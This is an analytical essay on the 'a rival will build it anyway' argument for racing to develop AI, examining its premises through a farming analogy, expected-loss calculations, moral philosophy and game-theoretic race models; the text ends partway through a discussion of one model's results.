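# The "A Rival Will Build It Anyway" Argument: What It Assumes and How the Assumptions Have Held Up

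## The argument and the claims it rests on

A common argument for developing a dangerous technology is that a rival will build it anyway, so we should build it first. People who make this argument usually concede the danger. They believe that nobody can now prevent the technology from being built, and that the only open question is who builds it first.

The reasoning is older than the AI industry. Refugee physicists who urged the American government to take up uranium research in 1939 feared that Germany would make an atomic bomb. Ten years later the supporters of the hydrogen bomb pointed to the Soviet Union. (A fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium, while a hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light hydrogen atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful.)

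In AI the argument turns up both between companies and between countries. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, made both versions in neighboring sentences. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote of the industry: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." If every company in the democracies stopped, the essay continues, authoritarian countries would simply keep going. (In September 2026 Amodei called on AI firms to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).)

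American politicians mostly use the version of the argument in which the rival is another country. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples from both parties. Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer expects a country that falls behind China on AI to fall behind everywhere. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, used the same reasoning against European-style regulation, so the argument now serves to oppose rules on building AI as well as to justify building it. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Americans who make the argument name the Chinese as the rival, the Chinese name the Americans, and Europeans and Indians name both.

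### Four premises

The one-sentence version combines several claims, and each could be true while the others are false. A small example helps to separate them. Anna and Ben own neighboring farms near the coast. Both irrigate from shallow wells, which draw on a layer of fresh groundwater that floats on salt water. A deep well with a strong pump would give either of them much better harvests, but hard pumping can also pull the salt upward and ruin the water under both farms. Anna knows this, but she reasons that Ben will drill a deep well anyway, so she had better drill first.

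Anna relies first on the *commitment premise*, that the rival is determined to build the technology, and able to, whatever we do. Ben has made up his mind, he has the money and a driller, and he would go ahead even if Anna left her land alone. That last claim is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and counterfactuals are hard to check. If Anna drills in May and Ben drills in June, his well does not show that he would have drilled without hers. The same problem arises with the Soviet bomb. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, holds that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused the Soviet Union to develop its arsenal. Anyone who applies the commitment premise to that case has to hold that the Soviet Union would have built one anyway, and the fact that it did build one is consistent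 with both views.

The *timing premise* is that if we hold back, the rival will finish at about the time we would have. Ben's pump would be running by next summer, and so would Anna's. In Amodei's sentence, "others will do so" states the commitment premise and "nearly as fast" states the timing premise. The two are separate, since a rival can be fully committed and still be fifteen years away, but people tend to hear them as one claim.

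The next claim is the *worse-version premise*, that the outcome is worse if the rival has the technology first than if we do. Anna would fit a salt gauge and stop the pump when the reading climbed. She thinks Ben would pump day and night. Because the premise only compares the two outcomes, Anna can accept it and still believe that her own well is a bad idea. The premise also covers two different fears. One is the fear of accidents, as when a writer in TIME described the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, the future may end up with a more reckless one. The other is Vance's fear of what a rival would deliberately do with technology that works properly.

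The last of the four premises, the *no-speed-up premise*, is that our own work does not make the rival start, hurry or succeed sooner. Ben can see Anna's drilling rig. It may give him the idea of a deep well, or lead him to bring forward one he had planned for the autumn. Her borehole may also show him how deep the good water lies and save him months of trial holes. The premise is false if any of these effects is large enough to matter.

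Arbel and Tokson describe several ways a leader's work in AI could reach a follower: published papers, hired-away researchers, espionage, and distillation, which is training one AI model on another's outputs so that it cheaply gains some of the other's abilities. News of a success may also help. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about the method. They say the release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

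A single statement can assert the commitment premise and weaken the no-speed-up premise. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes an email that Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sent to colleagues in July 2017 with an article on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," Musk wrote. He was strongly asserting China's determination, but also predicting that whatever OpenAI developed would end up helping China.

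### What counts as a race

People who make the argument often describe the situation as a race. Here, a race is a contest in which each side speeds up mainly to arrive before the other. Two farmers who drill wells in the same dry summer are racing if each moves the date forward to beat the other, but not if each is drilling because of the drought. In the classic arms race, as the writer in TIME explains it, both sides pay for more and more weapons and neither gains on the other.

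People disagree about whether AI development fits the description. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that talk of a race has grown and that some people believe one has begun, but rejects the view that countries were already racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Mateusz points out that for years "the AI race" could mean either a contest for world domination or just one more economic competition. Which one a speaker means matters a great deal, because the winner gets something different in each.

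### Two conditions that usually go unsaid

Even if all four premises are true, Anna has no reason to drill first unless doing so benefits her, since it does not stop Ben from drilling second. The argument therefore also needs the *usable-lead condition*, which is that being first gives us something we can use, such as safety, bargaining power or time for precautions. If Ben's pump starts three weeks after hers and the salt still rises, Anna has gained only three weeks of water. With a full season's lead, she could learn from the gauge how much pumping the ground can take, and show the readings to Ben or the water authority before he starts.

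People differ widely on what a lead in AI would be good for. Amodei modestly wants the democracies to have a buffer of a few years, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully while still comfortably beating the autocracies. The lead shrinks as they take that extra care, so it has to be longer than the delay the precautions cause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea of an American race to AGI, wrote of a much larger prize, a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz compares this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. Mateusz then separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage from the claim that the United States can get it under present conditions, and soon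 enough to justify the investment. If only the first is true, the winner might end up with a stronger negotiating position, or with the ability to win a war at the price of heavy losses.

A country can also be first and gain no usable lead. The blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison perhaps won that race and became rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The post applies this to AI only on the assumption that AI is a normal transformative technology, no more important than electricity or cars. Readers who expect far more from AI will reject the comparison, and the disagreement is then about the usable-lead condition rather than about China.

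The remaining claim, the *no-better-option condition*, is that no other response, such as an agreement, a defense or research without deployment, would do better than building first. Anna could offer Ben a signed limit on pumping, with a meter on each well. She could dig a rainwater reservoir, so that salt in the ground would hurt her less. She could drill a narrow test hole and cap it. Each of these might be better than the deep well, even if she is right about everything Ben intends.

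Mateusz argues that a defense of racing must show that the United States would end up better off than under some other strategy, not just better off than China. A race can widen a country's lead over its rival and still leave both worse off than when they started.

People who make the argument seldom state these two conditions. Mateusz finds that advocates of racing mostly just advise reaching powerful AI before rivals do, without saying how a country would use its lead. Amodei is more explicit than most. In the closing pages of *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a determined set of competitors, a short delay between them, a fear of subjugation by autocracies, and a use for the lead. He expects little from an agreement to stop because nobody has a meaningful way to enforce it. Besides building quickly, he favors denying the autocracies chips and the machines that make them. He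 doesn't discuss in those pages whether American work speeds up anyone else's.

### The timing premise can fail in two directions

Let *B* be the time we would need to build, and *R* the time until the rival would finish if we held back. The timing premise is that *R* is close to *B*. Suppose Anna needs three months to drill her well. If Ben would also finish in about three months if she held back, the premise holds.

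Now suppose that Ben still has to save up and would finish in four years. Then *R* is 48 months and *B* is 3, so Anna can wait until month 45 (*R* − *B*) and still tie with him. In the meantime she can study the groundwater or negotiate, and Ben may lose interest. Suppose instead that Ben's driller is already on site and will strike water in two weeks. Then Anna can't finish first, and her well would only add a second pump to the same groundwater. She might still want one, to avoid depending on Ben or to have something to bargain with, but "we should build it too" is a different argument from "we should build it first" and needs its own reasons.

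Anna's calculation is easy only because she knows *R*. A government estimating a secret foreign program does not know it, and planning a late start is of little use if the government learns too late that the rival has sped up. Chance matters too. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which two states choose, in each period, whether to build and use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Knowledge grows partly by chance in the model, so the state that is behind may catch up or overtake the other. A leader that waits can therefore learn more about the technology but risks losing its lead.

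### Three conclusions people draw

From the belief that a rival will build the technology anyway, people go on to at least three different conclusions.

One is that we *must* build it, and build it first. This is the full argument, and it needs all six claims. The next section calculates how sure one has to be of each.

Another is that we *may* build it, because it makes no difference. Anna says that the salt is coming whatever she does, so she might as well have a few good harvests. This is more an excuse than a plan, and it doesn't need a usable lead. It needs the commitment, timing and no-speed-up premises, and also the premise that her pump adds no harm on top of Ben's, which is not part of the must-build version. Taken strictly, it conflicts with the worse-version premise, because if the outcome depends on who drills first, Anna's choice makes a difference. A developer who claims both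 that the technology will arrive just the same without them and that the world is much safer because they are building it has to weaken one of those claims. Whether "it makes no difference" would excuse anyone if it were true is a moral question that also belongs to the next section.

The third conclusion is that we should do the research as insurance, without deploying the result. Anna drills her test hole, measures the salt and caps it. For a weapon this could mean designing and perhaps testing it without building a stockpile, and for AI it could mean training and studying a model without releasing it. This conclusion rests on weaker assumptions about the rival, because Anna needs to think only that Ben might drill, not that he will. The test hole also lets her wait longer before deciding. In the sum above, if Ben is 48 months away and the test hole cuts her drilling time from three months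 to one, her latest start moves from month 45 to month 47.

Insurance depends more heavily on the no-speed-up premise, though. From Ben's side of the fence, a rig drilling a test hole looks much like one drilling a well, and he may not believe her when she says she means to cap the hole. Her research results can also reach him even if she never pumps.

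## When the conclusion follows from the claims

The argument compares two courses of action with uncertain results, so one way to test it is to compare their expected losses. An expected loss adds up the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Four numbers go into the comparison:

- *q* is our chance of being first if we build.
- *p* is the chance that the rival builds if we do not.
- *Lm* is the loss if we are first.
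- *Lr* is the loss if the rival is first.

Expected loss if we build = *q* · *Lm* + (1 − *q*) · *Lr*

Expected loss if we hold back = *p* · *Lr*

Each loss is relative to a world in which nobody has the technology, and *Lm* includes whatever happens when the rival gets it second. For simplicity, the formula for building leaves out the chance that both projects fail. Including that chance would make the expected loss from building somewhat smaller.

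Suppose *Lm* = 10, *Lr* = 20, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of the losses affects the choice. The expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 if we build and 0.9 × 20 = 18 if we hold back. The argument therefore succeeds, even though our own version would do serious harm and there is a 10% chance that nobody would have built it otherwise.

A little algebra shows why. Building is better whenever

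1 − *p* < *q* · (1 − *Lm* / *Lr*)

The left side, here 0.1, is the chance that holding back would prevent the technology from being built. The right side, here 0.4, is our chance of being first multiplied by the share of the rival's loss that we would avoid by being first.

The commitment premise is a claim about *p*, and the worse-version premise is a claim about the gap between *Lm* and *Lr*, which a usable lead helps to create. The timing and no-speed-up premises are harder to spot because they are assumptions about what stays the same. *Lr* is the same on both lines, as if it made no difference when the rival arrived or whether we had been racing. The no-better-option condition is the assumption that two lines are enough.

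### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below the first changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Build | Hold back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | Build |
| The rival is only 50% likely to build | 12 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | Hold back |
| Our version is as bad as the rival's | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 20 | 18 | Hold back |
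| If we hold back, the rival comes later and does less harm | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | Hold back |
| Our work hastens the rival, and haste raises both losses by half | 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 18 | 18 | Tie |

With these numbers, the break-even value of *p* is 0.6, so someone who thinks the rival will "probably" build, and means 55% by it, should hold back.

If a danger strikes everyone alike, our version is as bad as the rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a catastrophe from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, would fall on both the winner and the loser of the race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) pictures rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that another city will get the prize first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and if they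 hold soldiers, the winning city gains nothing by being first.

Most people who make the argument think that part of the danger is shared and part depends on who is first. Adding the same extra loss to both *Lm* and *Lr* represents the shared part. With an extra loss of 60, they become 70 and 80, and building and holding back both have an expected loss of 72. A smaller shared loss favors building, and a larger one favors holding back. But if *p* is exactly 1, the shared loss cancels out however large it is, because it comes either way. Someone who is certain the rival will build can therefore leave even a risk of extinction out of the comparison, as long as it is the same whoever builds, but someone who is only 90% sure can't.

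In the next row, Ben's deep well is still four years off, so there is time for precautions that may reduce its harm. They only need to cut that harm by more than a third, from 20 to below about 13.3, to make holding back the better choice.

The last row shows how our own work affects the race. If the rival merely tries harder, so that our chance of being first drops from 0.8 to 0.5, building has a loss of 15, still lower than the 18 from not building. Building loses its advantage when haste also makes the result more dangerous, and there are reasons to expect that in AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would probably leave the world less time to work out how to keep AI to its makers' aims. It would also draw people and money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

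*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and could develop safely or unsafely. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A game is very different from a government program, but if the pattern carries over, racing would raise *Lr* more than *Lm* whenever the rival is behind. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing may also bring in an opponent who would otherwise have stayed out.

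### How sure one has to be

The argument's six claims come in degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. With the starting values of *p* and *q*, our version could be nearly as bad as the rival's, with a loss of 17 against 20, and building would still be slightly better, with an expected loss of 17.6 against 18 for not building. If *p* falls to 0.7, building is better only if *Lm* is below 12.5.

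The trade-off can also weaken the argument. Suppose the rival is 80% likely to build, our version would cause a loss of 12, the loss from the rival's version falls from 20 to 18 if it arrives later, and haste adds a tenth to the losses from racing. A supporter could call every premise roughly true, yet the expected loss is 14.96 from building now and 14.4 from holding back.

Another mistake is to give each of the six claims a probability and multiply them. At 70% each, the product is about 12%, which would seem to refute the argument. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of reasoning the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. The leading example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, and so a 2% chance of winning it. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of the hurdles, and prediction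 markets gave him a 74% chance of clearing the other two, compared with 25% under Silver's method. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster had thought, and the later probabilities should reflect that.

Claims about a rival are linked in a similar way. A rival that has already committed money and people is more likely to be close behind us and less likely to need our work to motivate it. Anyone who accepts the commitment premise should therefore assign a higher probability to the timing and no-speed-up premises. But a rival close behind also leaves us a shorter lead, which makes the usable-lead condition less likely to hold.

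Yudkowsky also criticized an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. Kaufman replied that its probabilities were already conditional and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. He is right that multiplication is sound when each probability assumes the earlier claims are true. But people find such probabilities hard to estimate, because they have to imagine how the world would look if those claims had turned out true.

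We can set limits on the chance that all six claims are true even without knowing how they are connected. Adams and Levine, in a paper on probability and logic, state a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If each claim is 90% likely, the uncertainties add up to 60%, so the chance that all six are true is at least 40%. It is also at most 90%, the probability of any single claim. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 53%, which is only one point in that range. If each claim is 70% likely, the range is zero to 70%.

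Even a correct estimate of the probability that every claim is true would not be enough to decide whether to build, because the choice also depends on how much we lose if some claims are false. In the starting example, building is still the better choice after accounting for the 10% chance that the rival would never have built.

### Adding an agreement to the comparison

The comparison so far leaves out any third choice, such as an agreement. If you fear that someone will build a machine that seizes control of the world, you can try to build a safer one first. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests also considering how to stop anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are.

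Suppose we propose an agreement that works with probability *a*, and that if it works nobody builds and the loss is zero. If we would notice a breach quickly, we could go back to building, though we might have lost some of our lead during the talks. Say our chance of being first is then 0.5 instead of 0.8. The expected loss from building is now 15, so the expected loss from trying the agreement is (1 − *a*) × 15, which is less than the 12 from building right away whenever *a* is above 0.2. If we would find out about a breach only once the rival had finished, failure means the full loss of 20, and *a* has to be above 0.4 for the agreement to be the better choice.

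An agreement with a 30% chance of working is therefore worth trying if we could catch a cheat in time (10.5 against 12), but not if we couldn't (14 against 12). Inspection is valuable because it can make cheating less attractive and limits what we lose if the rival cheats.

People who take the rival's determination as fixed have in effect set *a* to zero. Grace objects that they infer this determination from the wrong evidence. Many groups are building AI as fast as they can, but that doesn't establish that doing so is in their interest. If it is not, they are making a mistake, and there may be some hope of talking them out of it. The next section uses payoff tables and race models to examine how the two sides' choices interact.

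### Whether the argument excuses the builder

The argument so far has not specified whose losses *Lm* and *Lr* count. If they count only Anna's, the comparison shows what is prudent for her but leaves out the losses of other households along the coast, who may drink from the same groundwater. Similarly, a government that greatly prefers its own supremacy to a rival's might put *Lm* at 10 and *Lr* at 20, where a neutral country would put both at 20. On the neutral country's numbers, holding back is better. A moral defense of building has to count everyone's losses.

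Even then, a favorable sum may not excuse the person who does the harm. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; published in Polish in the journal *Etyka*, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if the scientist doesn't. In the formula, *p* is 1 and *Lm* equals *Lr*, so the loss is the same whether or not the scientist takes the job. This excuse is used to support the claim that "we may build it", but it doesn't give anyone a reason to build it first.

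Glover notes that the excuse would also apply to hired killers and gas chamber guards, since somebody else is always willing to do the work. Most people refuse to take the excuse seriously in such cases, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to fault.

Glover distinguishes the argument that someone else will do it anyway from a weaker excuse, which is that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal the lunch of one of a hundred villagers. A week later they want to do it again, but some have moral doubts. One points out that each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody notices the loss of a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl and believes that this harmed no one, but the villagers go as hungry as they did the first time. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable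 harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, here a hundredth. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

The principle defeats the bandits' excuse but not the scientist's. If one bandit stays at home, the village keeps a hundred beans. If the scientist turns the job down, the laboratory hires somebody else and the weapons are the same. A developer who says "we are only one of many" is talking like a bandit, and has to answer for a share of what the many do together. "Someone will take our place" is a different claim, and it needs evidence that the replacement would really come and would do as much. (For AI developers, that is partly a question about the labor market, which comes up later.)

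Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help. Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover replies that a fair version of the question has to include the circumstances. It becomes "what if every scientist took such a job when an equally able person would otherwise take it?", and the answer is again that nothing changes. Leaving the circumstances out can be disastrous. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff that ignored how others would react might decide to disarm and then be destroyed.

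Glover thinks the better reply is to look for side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere that the next candidate might not have done. If the scientist accepts, colleagues who respect them may conclude that such work is respectable, while refusing on principle would do a little to discredit it. Taking the job and deliberately working slowly would mean lying every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of the scientist's life. Sometimes these effects feed on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who sells makes the next more likely to sell.

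All this is often enough to make the job wrong, but not always. Glover describes a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, and he accepts the excuse in such a case. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* holds that even a morality of consequences cannot justify this form of argument. It criticizes Tony Blair, who as Britain's prime minister remarked in 2002 that someone else would supply the arms if Britain did not. Glover's position seems better, because if the consequences really are the same in every respect, someone who cares only about consequences has no grounds to object.

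Bernard Williams objected to judging such cases by consequences alone. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he describes George, a new chemistry PhD who is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory won't go away if he refuses, and that the job will certainly go to a contemporary who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. Because George is told that it would be worse if the other man did the work, his case is closer than the scientist's to "we must build it".

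Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, implies that George should obviously take the job. Its defenders can call his refusal squeamish, since it would leave his family poorer and the weapons more advanced just so that he can feel clean. Williams replies that this charge assumes what it is supposed to prove. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and he doesn't treat it as one unpleasant feeling to weigh against others. Calling the belief a feeling doesn't show that it is mistaken.

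This rests on what Williams calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. If George accepts it, his decision depends on what a more zealous chemist wants. He may have built his life around opposing these weapons, and he would have to give that up because someone else's plans had changed which choice leads to the better outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense of the unity between a person's convictions and actions.

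Williams accepts that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In a companion example, a traveler named Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one himself, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. The stakes therefore matter, and a builder who sincerely believes that millions of lives depend on being first can claim to be more like Jim than like George. But unlike Jim, the builder has to guess what will happen if he refuses.

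Glover replies to Williams that people can set aside a moral feeling without losing their integrity if, on reflection, it does not fit with their other beliefs. An atheist who was brought up to go to church may feel guilty on a Sunday morning and rightly ignore it. Glover also thinks we confuse judging acts with judging people. We may admire someone who can't bring himself to do a terrible thing and still think he ought to have done it. He adds that keeping one's hands clean can be selfish when other people suffer for it. These replies weaken the integrity objection where the consequences are clear, but they are less convincing in George's case, because he would be reversing a considered conviction on the basis of a prediction about one other chemist.

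The objection is also limited to people who have a deep commitment against the work. An engineer who has always dreamed of building the machine gives up no conviction by building it. If that engineer's work is wrong, it must be for another reason, such as the harm it does or the risk it imposes on people who never agreed to it.

Glover ends by worrying that the excuse could catch on. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, describes the danger as people rationalizing all sorts of terrible behavior with specious claims that it makes no difference. Glover replies that thoughtful people would notice the excuse spreading and redo their calculations, and that when the excuse is good, it may sometimes be best not to advertise it. A lone scientist might manage to keep quiet, but governments and companies make the argument in speeches and published essays, where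 their rivals can read it.

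## What happens when both sides reason this way

Suppose Anna has convinced herself that Ben will drill a deep well anyway, when he has only read about deep wells and thinks they cost too much. She rents a rig. Ben sees it and reasons as she did that his neighbor will pump whatever he does, so he had better not come second. He hires a driller. Anna feels vindicated when she finds out, because Ben now looks like the determined rival she took him for. Ben feels the same about her. Each now has evidence for the commitment premise, but only because the other acted on that premise.

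Each side wrongly treats what the other did as a sign of what the other would have done anyway. The no-speed-up premise failed first, which made the commitment premise look true. *Against racing to AGI* warns of the same loop between countries. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to stay safe and that mutual restraint is hopeless, and so bring about the race it predicted. A government may contribute to this loop before it starts any work, because if it announces that a foreign program leaves it no choice, the foreign planners can quote the announcement when they ask for money.

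Each side also assumes that the other's version would be worse. If Anna and Ben each count only their own harvest, both can be right, since each may do worse by coming second. But people who make the argument about AI usually mean that the world would be worse off if the rival got there first. The two sides then rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders, so at most one can be right. An outsider who knows only that each side says this about the other has no reason to believe one over the other.

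With more than two parties, the most alarmed one can lead the others to build. Suppose five companies each estimate the chance that somebody else will build the technology if they do not. The true chance is 40%, and their estimates are 20%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 70%. Under the previous section's starting numbers, building is the better choice if that chance is above 60%. The estimates are right on average, and four companies hold back, but the fifth builds. The other four now have a rival that is building, so the argument may favor building for them too. An extreme estimate becomes more likely as the number of companies grows.

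Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that they could sprint more carefully than Bob.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game

Game theorists study such situations with payoff tables, which list what each side gets from every combination of choices. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the table that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and change it in three steps. The numbers below are our payoffs, and the rival's mirror them. Higher numbers are better, but only their order matters.

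| Outcome | Supporters' view | Mutual racing is more dangerous | Winning alone is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only we race | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Supporters of the argument see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, we get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, we get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other side does. Both sides race and get 2, though both could have had 3 by holding back.

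Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1, because a race raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control. Both sides are then worse off if they race, but each would still rather race than let the rival win, which pays 0. Their choices would change only if mutual racing were worse than letting the rival win. A footnote says that extinction may well be worse, but the payoffs don't include this possibility.

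They then cut the payoff from winning alone to 3, because the winner might not gain complete dominance. They conclude that racing is now only *weakly* dominant, meaning sometimes better and never worse. If the rival holds back, we get the same payoff whether or not we race (3 against 3), but if the rival races, we do better by racing (1 against 0), so a government with the slightest suspicion of its rival would race.

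Their case at this stage therefore also depends on the claim that one side's choice changes the other's, whereas the table treats the two choices as independent. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if we do. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 to us. Holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so it is better if our restraint brings the rival's chance of racing below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would make a rival substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race whatever we do.

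The last column adds the benefits of cooperation, which makes this a trust game. If the rival holds back, we do better to hold back (5 against 3), and if the rival races, we do better to race (1 against 0). The game has two stable outcomes, both sides holding back or both racing. These are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a starker version, in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. They accept the supporters' belief that the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond people at almost every mental task, would bring a decisive military advantage, but they argue that winning alone would still be a poor result. A nuclear-armed rival that shared the belief would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the makers lost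 control of a system that could defeat a superpower's army, they would be in mortal danger. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

In a trust game, each side's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is better if the chance that the rival races is below about 89%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and 1, the limit is 67%. The more mutual restraint is worth, the less sure a side needs to be that its rival will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections would not have to be perfect.

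Two sides in a trust game can still race out of suspicion alone, as Anna and Ben did. But reassurance works better there than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to cheat even when it is sure the other will cooperate.

The two games differ in whether each side would rather win alone or have nobody build the technology. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that builds even at the risk of human extinction. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore builds, as the lower risk. Katzke and Futerman point out that both governments would still prefer that neither built one. That shared preference helps only if each government becomes confident enough in the other's restraint to lower estimates like the 20%.

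Grace's point that people may be racing by mistake is also a reason not to infer the payoffs from their behavior. If chess champions play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, it is not really a chess tournament. In the TIME essay, Grace points out that somebody can at least in theory win an arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Whether to hurry depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one developer's caution protects everyone, and how bad it is to come second. The answer may also differ from person to person. Most of us have little at stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, but their researchers and investors may have a lot.

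This is a good reason not to assume the rival's course is fixed, but a rival who races by mistake still builds the technology unless somebody corrects the mistake in time.

### How close rivals are, and how bad a disaster would be

The tables offer only two choices and do not show who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that includes both safety and capability. Each team has a randomly assigned capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. The model also includes a level of enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

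If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises safety to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. A close race is dangerous because the leader can take few precautions without risking being overtaken.

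Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to drop precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a little from each precaution it drops. With five teams, the risk is 60% without any knowledge and about 67% in the other two cases.

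Armstrong and colleagues note exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

In the model above, a team at full enmity loses no more from a disaster than from a rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be worse than total defeat. In its model, two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. The key number is the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning safely. A value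 of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

The states can be in one of four "worlds", depending on this cost and on how evenly matched they are. The costs below come from the paper's formulas for a winner-take-all contest in which luck plays a small part.

| World | Stable outcome | Cost of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, for equal states |
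| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9, for equal states |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9, for equal states |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | About 1.0 to 3.7, if the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice |

When two states are evenly matched, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, so restraint is attractive only if a state has much to lose by racing. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the limits of the Trust world fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If luck plays a larger part, with the paper's uncertainty setting at 0.2 instead of 0.1, racing raises the chance of winning only to 68%, and the limits fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

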